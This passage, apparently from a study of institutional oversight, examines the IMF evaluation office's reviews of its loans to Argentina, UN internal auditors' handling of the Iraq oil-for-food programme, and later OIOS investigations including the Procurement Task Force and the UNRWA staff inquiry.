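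The report could still influence later loans. The rule the Board adopted in January 2016 continued to allow very large loans to countries whose debt was not highly likely to be sustainable, if money from other sources made the debt safer. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office warned that this gave the directors a greater duty to check that such loans were justified.

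## The IMF's evaluators and the loans to Argentina, 2018–2026

Less than two years after the IEO published its report on the Greek loan, the IMF approved the largest loan in its history, to Argentina. It was also the first loan under the 2016 lending rule to a country whose debt the Fund judged sustainable but not with high probability, a category that staff call the gray zone. Christine Lagarde was still managing director. The loan is therefore a test of whether evaluation changes what the Fund does.

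### Six weeks from request to approval

Mauricio Macri became president of Argentina in December 2015, and foreign governments, particularly the United States, welcomed his program of market reforms. He lifted capital controls, and high interest rates drew in short-term foreign money, which began to leave in early 2018. The most detailed account of what followed is de Las Casas and Pérez-Verdía's *The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy in the 2018 Stand-By Arrangement for Argentina* (2024), a background paper for a wider IEO evaluation.

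On May 8, 2018, Macri asked the Fund's management for a loan and immediately announced the request publicly, which surprised the Fund. On June 20 the Board approved $50 billion over three years, the largest loan in dollar terms that any country had obtained from the Fund. Relative to quota, it was smaller than Greece's 2010 loan, at 1,110 percent compared with 3,212 percent.

Major shareholders backed the loan from the start. Before the negotiations, Argentine officials met senior US Treasury officials to ask for their support in the Board's vote, a step that de Las Casas and Pérez-Verdía call common for large emerging economies. That November, Macri publicly thanked President Trump for the "huge support" of the United States.

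The Fund followed the letter of its rules on consulting the Board. The directors met informally three times before the vote, although the note for the second meeting omitted the proposed size of the loan. The directors complained that public statements by Argentina and management had left them "cornered". Lagarde conceded that "there could have been more notice".

### The disagreement among staff

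In June 2018 the Fund's standard analysis suggested Argentina's debt was sustainable with high probability, but staff put it in the gray zone out of caution. The loan did not calm investors, the peso fell sharply, and by the autumn several departments wanted private creditors to accept a debt restructuring before the Fund paid out more. The department responsible for Latin America disagreed because it thought a restructuring would cause political and economic upheaval and a redesigned program could still work.

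Staff gave management three options: stop the program, double it to at least $100 billion, or redesign it. One version of the redesign would have cut the loan to about $10 billion and forced a restructuring. Management rejected that version during the Fund's annual meetings in Bali and proposed $57 billion with faster payments, which the Board approved on October 26.

Management had also asked staff to rerun the debt analysis several times with different assumptions. Some staff took this as pressure to "reverse-engineer" a result that met the lending criteria, while others thought management distrusted the analysis. The growth forecast caused a similar dispute. Argentina wanted a positive one, and management told staff to find a reasonable scenario within the government's range. Staff then spoke more frankly about the risks in private with certain directors, so some governments knew more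 than others, as in the Greek case.

In July 2019, at the loan's last review, the Fund's strategy department told management in a memo that the loan did not comply with the policy. The department's reviewers were reluctant to sign off, but its director did. The Fund had paid out about $45 billion by the time Macri lost a primary election on August 11 and the program collapsed. Argentina defaulted on debt the following May.

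De Las Casas and Pérez-Verdía reported "significant political pressure by parts of the membership" but found that management had shielded staff from most of it. Many staff still believed political considerations had outweighed technical ones, especially from the first review on.

In a 2004 report on Argentina's previous crisis, the IEO warned that an emphasis on "country ownership", meaning a government's commitment to its own program, could lead to weak policies. The Fund repeated the mistake in 2018 when, in the name of ownership, it accepted Macri's refusal to consider capital controls or a debt restructuring. Some staff and Argentine officials blame the election more than the program's design, but the Fund knew about the election when it approved the loan.

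The IEO's background paper left one of the main public accusations unresolved, treating it as outside its scope. The Bretton Woods Project's *New Independent Evaluation Office findings expose political pressures and over optimism* (2025) argues that the Fund breached its own charter by financing $45.1 billion of capital outflows. The charter bans the use of Fund money to meet a "large or sustained" outflow. The Fund's lawyers held that a program strong enough to restore confidence does not break this rule, but Argentina's next government and its Congress thought the loan had broken it.

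### The 2024 evaluation

The wider evaluation, *The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy* (Arora, de Las Casas and colleagues, 2024), appeared in December 2024. It examined 38 loans above the Fund's normal limits that began and ended between September 2002 and July 2023. These were about a third of the loans from the Fund's general resources but more than 80 percent of the money. The evaluators read internal documents, including records of Board meetings, and interviewed staff, directors, officials and outside experts. They also compared these loans with normal ones and drew on ten background papers.

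The evaluators thought the 2002 lending criteria had helped by forcing everyone to consider the main risks in a structured way. But political pressure on staff and management had remained strong in high-stakes cases, and most staff thought the criteria had not been enough to protect the Fund from it.

Only about a third of the very large loans succeeded, where success meant that the country neither took another loan soon afterwards nor had serious remaining weaknesses. This success rate was no better than that of normal loans, and the forecasts for the very large loans were more overoptimistic. Among countries with comparable needs, smaller and poorer ones were less likely to get a very large loan, though the evaluators could not tell whether this reflected unequal treatment.

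The evaluators found no "direct evidence" that staff had reverse-engineered their assessments. This finding deserves some weight, because the evaluators had access to confidential papers and interviewed many of the people involved. But it doesn't rule out political influence, because the criteria leave so much to judgment that staff under pressure could choose the more hopeful of two defensible assumptions without writing down anything improper.

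The IEO again published criticism of a decision that the United States and other major shareholders had supported. But it put the most specific material, including the meeting at the US Treasury, in a background paper whose cover page says the views are those of its authors and not necessarily the IEO's. The main report discusses pressure in more general terms.

### A clause for political exceptions

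The evaluators made five recommendations:

1. Review the policy on very large loans regularly. The Fund had not conducted a dedicated review since 2004.
2. Justify the design of each program more fully and disclose its risks to the Board.
3. Clarify the lending criteria, especially for countries in the gray zone.
4. Consult the Board better, and make more use of the staff's own reviews of past loans.
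5. Bring the policy into line with the Fund's system for managing risk.

In 2016 the IEO asked for procedures to limit political intervention, but the Board did not support the proposal. The IEO did not ask for them directly in its 2024 recommendations. Instead, as part of the first recommendation, it suggested that the Fund consider an "exceptional circumstances" clause, which would let the Board, in rare cases, approve a loan that failed some of the criteria but served a wider strategic purpose.

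The argument for the clause is that political loans will happen anyway and are better made openly. Staff would have less reason to stretch the criteria, and directors would have to take responsibility for the exception. The evaluators acknowledged the worry that governments would use the clause for countries that powerful shareholders favored.

Sean Hagan, a former general counsel of the Fund, agreed in *The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy* (2025) that the existing policy had failed but called the clause "very problematic". He wanted hard limits on lending to countries in the gray zone. The Bretton Woods Project cites his concern that the clause could become a loophole for politically motivated loans.

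Hard limits would have constrained the 2018 loan to Argentina, which was in the gray zone throughout. The clause probably would not have stopped the loan, because the Board broadly supported it, but the directors would have had to state that they were making an exception. Hagan's proposal is the stronger safeguard against pressure from major shareholders, but it might force the Fund to refuse a country that a large loan could have saved from default.

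Kristalina Georgieva, who succeeded Lagarde, supported two of the five recommendations outright and three with qualifications. She feared that the clause would stigmatize the countries that needed it and that the Fund would struggle to keep its use rare. The Board agreed with all five in December 2024. Most directors were willing to consider the clause at the next review of the policy, though many had reservations.

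### The ban on interfering with current programs

The IEO's terms of reference say it must avoid interfering with "operational activities, including current programs", but do not define those activities. Many people interviewed for the fourth external review of the IEO, *Managing Risks through Transparent Accountability* (García-Silva, Sembene and Jin, 2024), saw this vagueness as an obstacle to prompt evaluation. On a broad reading, almost everything the Fund does counts as ongoing, particularly in the difficult countries that most need an evaluation.

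The rule matters most for countries that borrow repeatedly. The 2024 evaluation excluded every program still running in July 2023, so it did not assess Argentina's 2022 loan. If Argentina always has a current program, someone can argue that evaluating the last one would interfere with it, as some officials argued about Greece in 2015. Argentina, Egypt and Ukraine now account for much of what countries owe the Fund, so the rule can delay scrutiny of the Fund's largest risks.

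The rule explains only part of the delay. The 2018 program stopped in August 2019, and its successor did not begin until 2022. The IEO could have started work in between, although Argentina was seeking a new loan from August 2020. The staff's review, which the Board discussed in December 2021, came three years before the IEO's.

The best argument for keeping the rule is that the Fund must present a single position in confidential negotiations. A critical report published during the talks could weaken that position or alarm investors, who are easily unsettled at such times. On August 29, 2018, Macri wrongly announced that the Fund had agreed to speed up its payments, and confidence in Argentina's economy fell.

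The third external review, in 2018, had asked the Board to make sure that the rule did not prevent useful evaluations of ongoing work. García-Silva and colleagues thought the existing wording was flexible enough. They noted that the IEO had evaluated the Fund's response to the COVID-19 pandemic while some of the emergency programs were still under way, and recommended more such early evaluations. But they considered the impact of a country's current loan the most sensitive subject, and thought that evaluating it would clearly hinder negotiations. Their advice therefore helps more with evaluating new policies than with evaluating loans to repeat borrowers.

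The World Bank's evaluators, unlike the IMF's, can assess projects while they are under way. The IMF could let the IEO report to the Board in confidence during a program and publish later, though such a report might leak, as the Inspection Panel's report on Qinghai did. A smaller change would be to state that the IEO can evaluate a finished loan even if the country has borrowed again.

### The 2025 loan

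In April 2025, four months after discussing the evaluation, the Board approved another loan to Argentina, of $20 billion over four years. The Fund paid out $12 billion immediately. Before the agreement, the writer Frank Vogl had said on the website of the Bretton Woods Committee, a group that supports the Fund and the World Bank, that there was "no prospect of Argentina repaying the Fund".

The evaluation had no visible effect on the rules for the 2025 loan. The criteria that the IEO had called too vague were still in force when the Board approved it. According to the IEO, the Board did not discuss management's plan for carrying out the recommendations until July 22, 2025. The plan set the 2026 annual meetings as the deadline for most actions, scheduled the full review of the policy for later, and left the exceptional circumstances clause to that review.

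The evaluation may have affected the discussion in less visible ways, for example by prompting directors to ask harder questions about risk. The first payment was 60 percent of the loan, compared with 30 percent in 2018. This is weak evidence either way, because the evaluators had objected to large early payments mainly where the borrower's reforms came later.

### Four reviews of the follow-up

Outside panels have reviewed the IEO four times, and each criticized how the Fund follows up on the IEO's recommendations. The table is based on a summary by García-Silva and colleagues. Its last column lists changes that followed each review, though the review may not have caused them.

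| Year and chair | Main criticism of follow-up | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| 2006, Karin Lissakers | No systematic way of tracking recommendations | Regular monitoring reports from 2007 |
| 2013, José Antonio Ocampo | Weak commitment from the Board and potential conflicts of interest for management | Internal auditors took over the monitoring reports in 2014 |
| 2018, Donald Kaberuka | Limited impact and a routine, bureaucratic process | A framework for dealing with old unfinished actions in 2019 |
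| 2024, Pablo García-Silva | Weak ownership of recommendations and a risk that the process becomes marginal | A permanent system for handling delays in 2025 |

Until 2014, the strategy department both helped write management's plans and reported on whether the Fund had carried them out, which was an obvious weakness. The department still leads the work on the plans, but the internal auditors now check whether the Fund has carried them out.

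The 2024 panel wanted management to explain delays to the Board in a written statement and the IEO to have a formal say on whether each plan matched the recommendations behind it. In the *Statement by the Managing Director on the Fourth External Evaluation*, Georgieva accepted that management was accountable for carrying out what the Board had endorsed. She was less enthusiastic about the written statement, because the monitoring reports already explained delays. The Board endorsed five of the panel's six recommendations and rejected the one on working with other institutions' evaluators. *Implementing Board–Endorsed Recommendations from the 2024 External Evaluation of the IEO* (2024) assigns only the recommendation on follow-up to management and staff, and the other four to the IEO.

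The IMF's *Fifteenth Periodic Monitoring Report on the Status of Management Implementation Plans* (2025), which the Board discussed that November, covers 48 promised actions in 11 plans. Staff had completed 24 of them, or 50 percent, which is slightly below the 54 percent in the previous report but above the average of 35 percent for the previous seven reports. Of the 24 still open, 16 were overdue, including 11 that had become overdue in the past year.

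These percentages measure activity more than change, because the auditors do not judge whether an action solved the problem the IEO had identified. One of the completed actions was a week of events about small developing states, and others were new guidance notes. Some promises also remain on the list for years. When the report came out, the Fund was only just ready to retire its plan for responding to an evaluation published in 2013. The auditors left the plan for responding to the 2024 evaluation of very large loans to their next report.

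### What staff and governments think of the IEO

The 2024 panel also surveyed staff, governments and outsiders, but only about 10 to 15 percent responded, far fewer than in earlier surveys. The panel described the 158 staff replies as "representative", which is doubtful with such a low response rate because people with strong opinions about the IEO may have been more likely to reply.

About 60 percent of the staff who responded considered the IEO independent or very independent, down roughly 20 percentage points from 2017. More than 80 percent thought management had at least some influence on the IEO's choice of topics, although its director makes that choice alone. Only 10 percent believed that working at the IEO would help their careers, which may make it harder for the office to recruit from inside the Fund.

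Of the 48 governments and directors' offices that rated how well the IEO supported the Board's oversight, over 90 percent answered "good" or "very good", compared with fewer than half of the outside respondents. The directors are in a better position to know, but they are judging an office they created and whose head they appoint.

### An evaluation of politics at the Fund

The panel had found no written record of why the IEO chose some topics and rejected others, and it asked the director to publish criteria. In 2025 the office adopted its first Evaluation Policy, which it says incorporates advice from the panel. The policy keeps the ban on interfering with current programs.

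On January 6, 2026, the IEO announced an evaluation of "Political Economy Considerations in IMF Work". In April, the IEO's *Progress Report to the IMFC on the Activities of the Independent Evaluation* (2026) listed it as still in development, with a detailed draft outline due in the second half of the year. The findings are therefore unlikely to appear before 2027.

The title could refer to pressure from major shareholders, to politics inside borrowing countries, or to both. The Board would find an evaluation of politics inside borrowing countries much easier to accept, since it would concern the borrowers more than the directors' own governments. Argentina's most recent loan, from 2025, runs until 2029. If the IEO excludes current programs, as it did in 2024, the evaluation will not assess whether politics influenced the decision to grant that loan.

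## UN internal auditors and the oil-for-food programme, 1996–2005

UN internal auditors can examine a programme while managers are still spending the money, so they have a better chance of stopping abuse than the IMF's evaluators, who usually study a loan after it has ended. The oil-for-food programme for Iraq, which ran from 1996 to 2003, was their largest test. Auditors from the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) worked on it for most of that time, but they never reviewed the prices in the contracts through which the Iraqi government collected about $1.8 billion in illegal payments.

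Most of the evidence about the auditors' work comes from the Independent Inquiry Committee, which Secretary-General Kofi Annan and the Security Council set up in April 2004 under Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Its investigators had full access to the UN's internal audit records, though some governments did not fully cooperate with the wider inquiry.

### The founding of OIOS

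In March 1993 Dick Thornburgh, a former US attorney general who was then running the UN's administration, told the Secretary-General that the organization almost totally lacked "effective means to deal with fraud, waste and abuse". He recommended an inspector general who would combine audit, inspection, investigation and evaluation, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005). In April 1994 the US Congress passed a law that held back part of the American contribution until the UN had an independent office of this kind. The General Assembly created the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) on July 29.

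General Assembly resolution 48/218 B, which created the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), was a compromise between an independent inspector general and an office that answered to the Secretary-General. It gave OIOS "operational independence under the authority of the Secretary-General". The Secretary-General appoints the head of OIOS to a single five-year term with the General Assembly's approval. The Secretary-General can remove the head only for cause and with the Assembly's approval, a protection that the director of the IMF's evaluation office does not have.

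On paper, OIOS could start any inquiry it thought necessary without managers' clearance and had a right to all relevant documents and witnesses, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Interim Report* (2005). But for programmes outside the UN's regular budget, it had to negotiate audit funding with the managers it wanted to audit.

### How the programme worked

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council banned countries from buying Iraqi oil. The sanctions contributed to severe shortages of food and medicine, so the Council later allowed Iraq to sell oil if the buyers paid into a UN-controlled account. Most of the money was for food, medicine and other civilian goods, and part of the rest compensated victims of the invasion. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought $34.5 billion of goods from 3,614 companies, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's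 *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005).

Iraq chose its own buyers and suppliers and used this freedom to demand payments outside the UN account. From late 2000, oil buyers had to pay a surcharge of up to 50 cents a barrel. Suppliers usually had to pay a kickback of at least 10 percent, which they added to the contract price. A company selling goods worth $1 million could submit a contract for $1.1 million, collect the full amount from the UN account and pass $100,000 to the Iraqi government. The surcharges brought in $229 million and the kickbacks about $1.55 billion.

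The programme also did much of what the Council had intended. A study for the inquiry found that it had maintained minimum standards of nutrition and health in Iraq.

### Too few auditors

OIOS had two audit posts for the programme in 1996–97, three in 1998–99, five in 2000–01 and six in 2002–03. These auditors also covered the UN Compensation Commission in Geneva, which paid claims arising from the invasion of Kuwait.

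The Independent Inquiry Committee compared these numbers with two UN benchmarks. Peacekeeping missions were supposed to have one auditor for every $100 million of annual spending, and other UN funds and programmes had about 12 for every $1 billion. The oil-for-food programme spent almost $16 billion in 2000, its peak year, so it would have needed about 160 auditors by the first benchmark and 190 by the second. This probably exaggerates the need, since large purchases of grain take fewer auditors per dollar than a peacekeeping mission does. But even a tenth of the lower figure would have been 16 auditors, about three times as many as OIOS had.

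OIOS was partly responsible for its shortage of staff. It asked for one or two extra posts at a time, and the inquiry found only one request from early 1998 onward that managers had refused, for a post at the Compensation Commission. The inquiry found no instance of OIOS warning the Secretary-General or the General Assembly that its staff was far too small for the programme.

### Managers with control over the money

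Benon Sevan, the head of the UN office that ran the programme, would have had to pay for many of these posts. In August 2000 Dileep Nair, the head of OIOS, proposed an assessment of the risks across the whole programme. His auditors hired the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to help with a first study, for about $70,000. In May 2001 Sevan refused to approve the expense, saying that the programme might not continue, and OIOS dropped the assessment. That same year, his office's move to new premises in New York added more than $3 million in rent and refurbishment costs.

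Sevan had a personal reason to avoid scrutiny. The inquiry concluded that from 1998 to 2001 he had asked Iraq for oil on behalf of a small trading company, which made about $1.5 million from it. It later concluded that he had also benefited financially. Sevan denied asking for the oil. His refusal to fund the assessment does not prove that he was hiding these dealings, but he should not have had the power to refuse.

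His record on audit was more mixed than this episode suggests. In 1999 he complained twice that nobody had properly audited the UN agencies working in northern Iraq, and called it "a matter of grave concern". He also told his staff to take the auditors' recommendations seriously. But he mostly pressed for audits of other people's work, and when OIOS asked his office where scrutiny was most needed, his office named Iraq rather than headquarters.

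The investigators at OIOS, who handle individual cases of suspected misconduct, faced similar obstacles. In May 2001 their director asked for two resident investigators to cover Iraq. Sevan turned her down 12 days later, citing the Iraqi government's complaints about the number of foreign staff. Iraq granted the investigators visas only once, for a sexual harassment case in 2000. They received 39 complaints about the programme in seven years, none of them about the companies selling humanitarian goods. The Independent Inquiry Committee thought this low figure suggested a "culture of non-reporting". Staff had no duty to report fraud and no protection against retaliation if they did.

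### What the auditors did not examine

The auditors completed 55 audits and wrote three summary reports. The table is based on the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Internal Audit Reports on the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005).

| Subject | Audits, 1996–2004 |
|---|---|
| Sevan's office, UN operations in Iraq and inspection contractors | 21 |
| Compensation Commission | 19 |
| Closing down the programme | 6 |
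| UN-Habitat's housing work in northern Iraq | 5 |
| Electricity project in northern Iraq | 2 |
| UN Treasury's management of the programme's money | 2 |
| Prices in the oil contracts | 0 |
| Prices and quality in the contracts for humanitarian goods | 0 |

Only four audits covered work at headquarters in New York, where UN staff processed the contracts. The auditors completed only two audits in the first two years, both of the Compensation Commission, and about two-thirds of the total in the last three years.

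Some of the audits were useful. One found that a company inspecting goods at the border might have overcharged the UN by $1.38 million, partly by billing for days when its inspectors were not at their posts. But others dealt with petty cash in Baghdad, hazard pay and travel claims. Outside the Compensation Commission, the auditors identified losses of only a few million dollars. They never looked for the kickbacks, which were worth hundreds of times as much.

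Audit staff said they had not examined the contracts because they were short of people and thought the greatest risks were in Iraq. They also believed the contracts were outside their authority because a Security Council committee approved the oil prices and reviewed the purchases. They still believed this in 2001, after newspapers had reported that Iraq was demanding kickbacks.

The auditors treated the Security Council's involvement as a reason not to examine the contracts. The Independent Inquiry Committee called this view "erroneous". The contracts were in Sevan's New York office, and the auditors had the right and the duty to test whether the prices were fair. A thorough audit "could have uncovered or confirmed" the kickback schemes. The shortage of staff is a weak excuse, because even a small team could have compared a sample of contracts with market prices. No rule required the auditors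 to avoid the contracts, and doing so protected the member states.

The auditors at OIOS were bolder with the Compensation Commission. In November 2002 the UN's legal office advised that OIOS could check the commission's arithmetic but not its quasi-judicial decisions on claims. OIOS disagreed, continued to audit the whole process and reported the dispute to the Secretary-General and the General Assembly. Neither appears to have acted on it, and the commission rejected most of the auditors' recommendations.

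### Who received the reports

The completed reports usually went to the UN's financial controller, its management department, its external auditors and Sevan's office. The General Assembly received a yearly summary of all OIOS's work. A government could ask for a summary of a particular audit, but not for the full report.

These yearly reports gave governments little information. From 1997 to 2003, they contained no overall assessment of the programme's risks and did not mention that Sevan's office had not carried out critical recommendations. Sevan negotiated hard over what OIOS disclosed, and the inquiry thought this had probably made the reports less candid. Nair told investigators that he did not want to overwhelm member states with paperwork and that they had seemed uninterested. He received only one question from a government about the programme while it ran, from Iraq.

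Follow-up on audit recommendations was also unreliable. The OIOS database contained 559 recommendations on the programme, 179 of them critical, and listed only 22 of the critical ones as not carried out. But when auditors returned to UN-Habitat, they found that managers had carried out just 11 of 45 earlier recommendations and had falsely reported another 12 as complete. The true number of critical recommendations not carried out was therefore probably higher than 22.

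In August 2000 Nair proposed to Louise Fréchette, the Deputy Secretary-General, that OIOS report directly to the Security Council on the programme. Sevan objected that this would confuse the roles of internal and external auditors. The director of audit nevertheless wrote at the end of November that OIOS intended to start reporting to the Council in January. According to Nair, Fréchette then telephoned to refuse, and he gave up.

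Because OIOS was under the Secretary-General, his deputy could block the reports to the Council, but Nair could have told the General Assembly about the refusal. The office's yearly report was meant to include any limits on its independence or resources. Nair also had more than four years left in the job, and the Secretary-General could not easily remove him. In the Albanian case, Werner Kiene, who chaired the World Bank's Inspection Panel, exposed management's conduct in a memo to the Bank's Board. Nair had comparable access to the UN's governing body but did not use it this way.

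When the UN released the audit reports in January 2005, a spokesman argued that they showed "a dynamic auditing process", according to UN News' *UN undertaking management review in response to early findings in Oil-for-Food probe*. This description was fair to the auditors, whom the inquiry praised for achieving more than one would expect from so few people. But until then the public had seen only one of the 58 reports, which was leaked to a trade website in 2004.

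### What Security Council members already knew

Better audits might not have persuaded the Council to act, because its members had information of their own. All 15 had seats on the 661 Committee, which supervised the sanctions imposed by Resolution 661. Its decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could block a proposal.

The committee's oil experts confirmed the surcharges, and newspapers reported them widely. Members agreed to warn the buyers but to little else. Russia, home to the most buyers, said there was not enough evidence, and an American proposal to limit sales to established companies failed. In October 2001 the United States and the United Kingdom got around the deadlock by withholding approval of the oil price until tankers had loaded, which made it harder for Iraq to set a price low enough to leave buyers room to pay a surcharge. Iraq ended the surcharges in September 2002.

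Members did even less about kickbacks. In 2001 and 2002, UN customs experts sent them at least 70 reports questioning the contract prices of goods, but the members appear to have held up only one of these contracts because of its price.

Iraq received $10.2 billion in illegal income from 1997 to 2003, more than four-fifths of it from oil smuggled outside the programme, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee. The United States tolerated Iraq's trade with Jordan and Turkey, while Russia and France were reluctant to act against the trade with Syria. Syria joined the Security Council in 2002 and could then block any inquiry into itself. UN inspectors had no mandate to check cargo outside the programme, so auditing their work would not have stopped this trade.

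The auditors' failure probably mattered more for the kickbacks. Any member could stop a contract for goods by objecting, so one government with good evidence could have acted alone. A detailed audit would have provided that evidence and made objections like Russia's harder to sustain. But the response to the 70 customs reports suggests that many members would have ignored an audit too. When Volcker presented his findings in September 2005, he criticized the Secretariat but also spread the blame widely among member states (UN News, *No single nation can match UN; credibility must be restored, says Volcker*, 2005).

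The case is therefore strong evidence that OIOS was not independent in practice from the managers it audited. It is weaker evidence about whether OIOS was independent from powerful governments, because OIOS mostly did not examine the decisions that interested those governments.

### The reforms

The inquiry's main proposal on audit was that OIOS report to an independent board accountable to the General Assembly. The board would review the office's plans and budget, make sure it had enough staff and help resolve its disputes with managers. The General Assembly adopted a weaker version, the Independent Audit Advisory Committee, and settled its terms of reference in 2007. OIOS remains under the Secretary-General's authority, and the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2024* (2023) describes the committee's role as advising the office on planning and budgeting.

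An advisory committee is still useful because it gives the General Assembly a view of the office's needs that doesn't come from the managers the office audits. If one had existed in 2001, it could have reported that Sevan had refused to pay for the risk assessment, though it could not have overruled him.

The inquiry also wanted the UN to set the number of auditors by a neutral formula based on spending and risk, not by bargaining with managers. OIOS's regular budget still goes to the General Assembly as part of the Secretary-General's proposals. But the office has grown much larger, with 325 staff and a budget of about $61 million in 2023, according to UNEG, a network of the UN's evaluation offices.

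In December 2004, before the inquiry had reported, the General Assembly gave member states access to full audit reports. This helped governments that knew which reports to request. The public gained access only in 2013, when OIOS began publishing its audit reports online, at first as a trial. At the end of 2005 the UN also adopted a policy to protect whistleblowers, and in 2006 OIOS set up a temporary team of fraud investigators.

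These reforms mostly concerned the Secretariat. The Security Council's sanctions committees still decide by consensus, so one member can block an inquiry, as Syria could in 2002.

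## UN investigators, member states and the Secretary-General, 2006–2026

OIOS had the right to examine the oil-for-food programme's contracts while the programme ran, but did not do so. In January 2006 it set up a temporary team, the Procurement Task Force, to look for fraud in UN purchasing. The team lasted three years and found a good deal of fraud.

### The Procurement Task Force

A scandal in the UN's purchasing department led to the task force. In August 2005 Alexander Yakovlev, a Russian procurement officer, pleaded guilty in New York to charges over bribes from companies that wanted UN contracts. Inga-Britt Ahlenius, a former auditor general of Sweden, had just become head of OIOS. Robert Appleton, a former US federal prosecutor who had worked for the Volcker inquiry into the oil-for-food programme, led the task force.

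In 2007 OIOS told the General Assembly that the task force had found ten significant cases of fraud and corruption in its first 18 months. The contracts involved were worth more than $610 million, but that figure overstates the damage because it includes the full value of each contract, even if the bribe behind it was small. OIOS identified losses closer to $25 million.

The best-known case was Sanjaya Bahel's. Bahel, an Indian official who had run a section of the procurement service, helped a friend's companies win contracts worth about $100 million, and the friend's family let him have a Manhattan apartment on favorable terms. A federal jury in New York convicted him in June 2007, and he was sentenced to about eight years in prison. Few internal UN investigations have ended in a criminal conviction, and Bahel's conviction shows that the task force's evidence could satisfy a court with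 stricter rules than the UN's own.

### Objections from Russia and Singapore

The task force also investigated Andrew Toh, a Singaporean who was one of the UN's most senior administrators. The UN disciplined him over his financial disclosures and his level of cooperation with the investigators, but not for corruption. Singapore's diplomats complained that the task force had denied him due process. The complaint was serious, though they had an obvious interest in defending a fellow citizen. UN staff under investigation had fewer protections than defendants in most national courts, and months of public suspicion of taking bribes are hard for an official to recover from.

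According to press reports at the time, Russia went further in late 2008, seeking wording in the General Assembly's budget committee that would have kept the task force's investigators out of later UN jobs. Besides Yakovlev, the procurement scandal had brought down Vladimir Kuznetsov, a Russian diplomat who chaired the Assembly's advisory committee on the budget. A New York jury convicted Kuznetsov in March 2007 of conspiring to launder some of the bribe money.

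The task force closed at the end of 2008, and OIOS's permanent Investigations Division took over its unfinished cases. The Associated Press reported in early 2010 that the UN had since sharply cut back fraud investigations and shelved several of the task force's cases.

Opposition from Russia and Singapore only partly explains why the task force closed. The UN had always meant it to be temporary, and Ahlenius herself wanted to move its work into the permanent division. But a temporary unit is easy to end because its opponents only have to block its renewal rather than win a vote to abolish it, and the Assembly's budget committee usually works by consensus. After 2008, the most important issue was whether the permanent division would keep the task force's staff, which depended on who ran the division.

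### Ahlenius and Ban Ki-moon

Ahlenius wanted to appoint Appleton as director, but Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon's office would not approve him. The post still had no permanent holder when her term ended in July 2010.

She wrote Ban a 50-page end-of-assignment report, and the Washington Post obtained it and published extracts that month. In it she called his conduct "deplorable" and accused him of having "strived to control" internal oversight instead of supporting it. She argued that operational independence meant little if the head of OIOS could not choose who ran its investigations. She also accused him of trying to set up a separate investigative unit outside her office.

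Ban's advisers replied that Ahlenius had left out important facts. They said OIOS's independence covered its audits and investigations but did not exempt it from the UN's recruitment rules. The Secretary-General made the final decision on posts this senior, and he expected to choose from a list that included women, which Ahlenius had not provided when she put forward Appleton.

Both sides had a reasonable case. The rule on women candidates applied throughout the Secretariat, where men held most of the senior posts, and Ban had said he aimed to change this. An office that investigates others for breaking staff rules would also struggle to justify asking for an exemption from them. But the UN could have settled a dispute about a shortlist in a few months by advertising the post again. Instead, the dispute left the division without a permanent director while it was supposed to absorb the task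 force's cases.

Ban may also have had a political reason to avoid Appleton. To win a second term, which he did in June 2011, he needed the support of all five permanent members of the Security Council, including Russia. There is no public evidence that Russia asked him to block the appointment or that he did so to please Russia, and Ahlenius's report gives only one side of the dispute. The dispute is better evidence of the limits of OIOS's independence from management. Under the rules, Ban could not remove Ahlenius without the Assembly's approval, but he could leave her most important subordinate's post empty.

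### The investigation of UNRWA staff

In January 2024 OIOS began investigating whether employees of UNRWA, the UN's agency for Palestinian refugees, had taken part in Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023. Powerful states wanted opposite results. Israel had given UNRWA's head, Philippe Lazzarini, a list of 12 employees it suspected. UNRWA dismissed staff on the list before anyone had investigated them, saying it needed to protect its ability to deliver aid. The United States and more than a dozen other donors suspended their funding. Many other governments regarded the accusations as part of a campaign to close the agency.

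OIOS finished investigating 19 employees in August 2024. It found that nine may have been involved in the attack. It had insufficient evidence against another nine and no evidence against the remaining one.

Kaplan and Bottary (2025), in *Identified Deficiencies in the United Nations (UN) Office of Internal Oversight Services*, set out the American criticism of this work. The two were senior officials in the office of the inspector general for USAID, the US foreign aid agency. That office had asked for the full report, received only a redacted version in October 2024 and called it "useless for our investigative purposes". It obtained the unredacted report a year later. The memo makes three main objections:

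1. OIOS said that it could not independently authenticate the evidence from Israel, because it saw only copies. The inspector general's office replied that nobody could expect to authenticate material captured from Hamas, and that OIOS had no evidence that any of it was false.
2. OIOS investigated only whether the employees had joined the attack. It drew no conclusions about whether they belonged to Hamas or other armed groups.
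3. OIOS reported that it had found nothing significant in the employees' email archives, but did not say which search terms it had used.

The objection about email is the strongest, since a reader cannot judge a search without knowing what the investigators searched for. The objection about authentication is weaker. OIOS needed "clear and convincing" evidence to find misconduct, and a lack of proof that the material was false did not meet that standard. If the accusing government kept the originals, investigators had good reason to be cautious.

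Kaplan and Bottary point out that in June 2024, while OIOS was still investigating, UNRWA issued a directive that explicitly banned staff from belonging to armed groups. They argue that OIOS could have widened its inquiry to cover Hamas membership, but a directive from June 2024 would have been a doubtful basis for judging what employees had done the previous October. The question of membership still mattered greatly to donors, and the inspector general's office investigated it separately. By December 2025 that office had referred 17 people to the State Department, which could bar them from US-funded work.

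The result gave neither side what it wanted, which is only moderate evidence of independence, since an office that wanted to avoid trouble might also have divided the cases evenly. Stronger evidence is that OIOS reported against nine employees of a UN agency whose survival was at risk, and declined to do so in ten other cases despite pressure from the largest contributor to the UN's budget.

The case also shows how much OIOS depends on governments for evidence. It has no power to compel a state to hand over anything, and during the war it had to work largely from what Israel chose to show it. In Albania, the Inspection Panel had other witnesses and the Bank's own files.

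### A second exception for the head of the office

In the month that OIOS completed the UNRWA investigation, Secretary-General António Guterres asked the General Assembly to set aside the single-term limit for the head of OIOS, one of the office's main protections. Fatoumata Ndiaye of Senegal had led the office since October 2019, according to the United Nations' *Fatoumata Ndiaye*, and her term was due to end on October 24, 2024. In the United Nations' *Extension of the appointment of the Under-Secretary-General for Internal Oversight Services* (2024), Guterres proposed to keep her for two more years.

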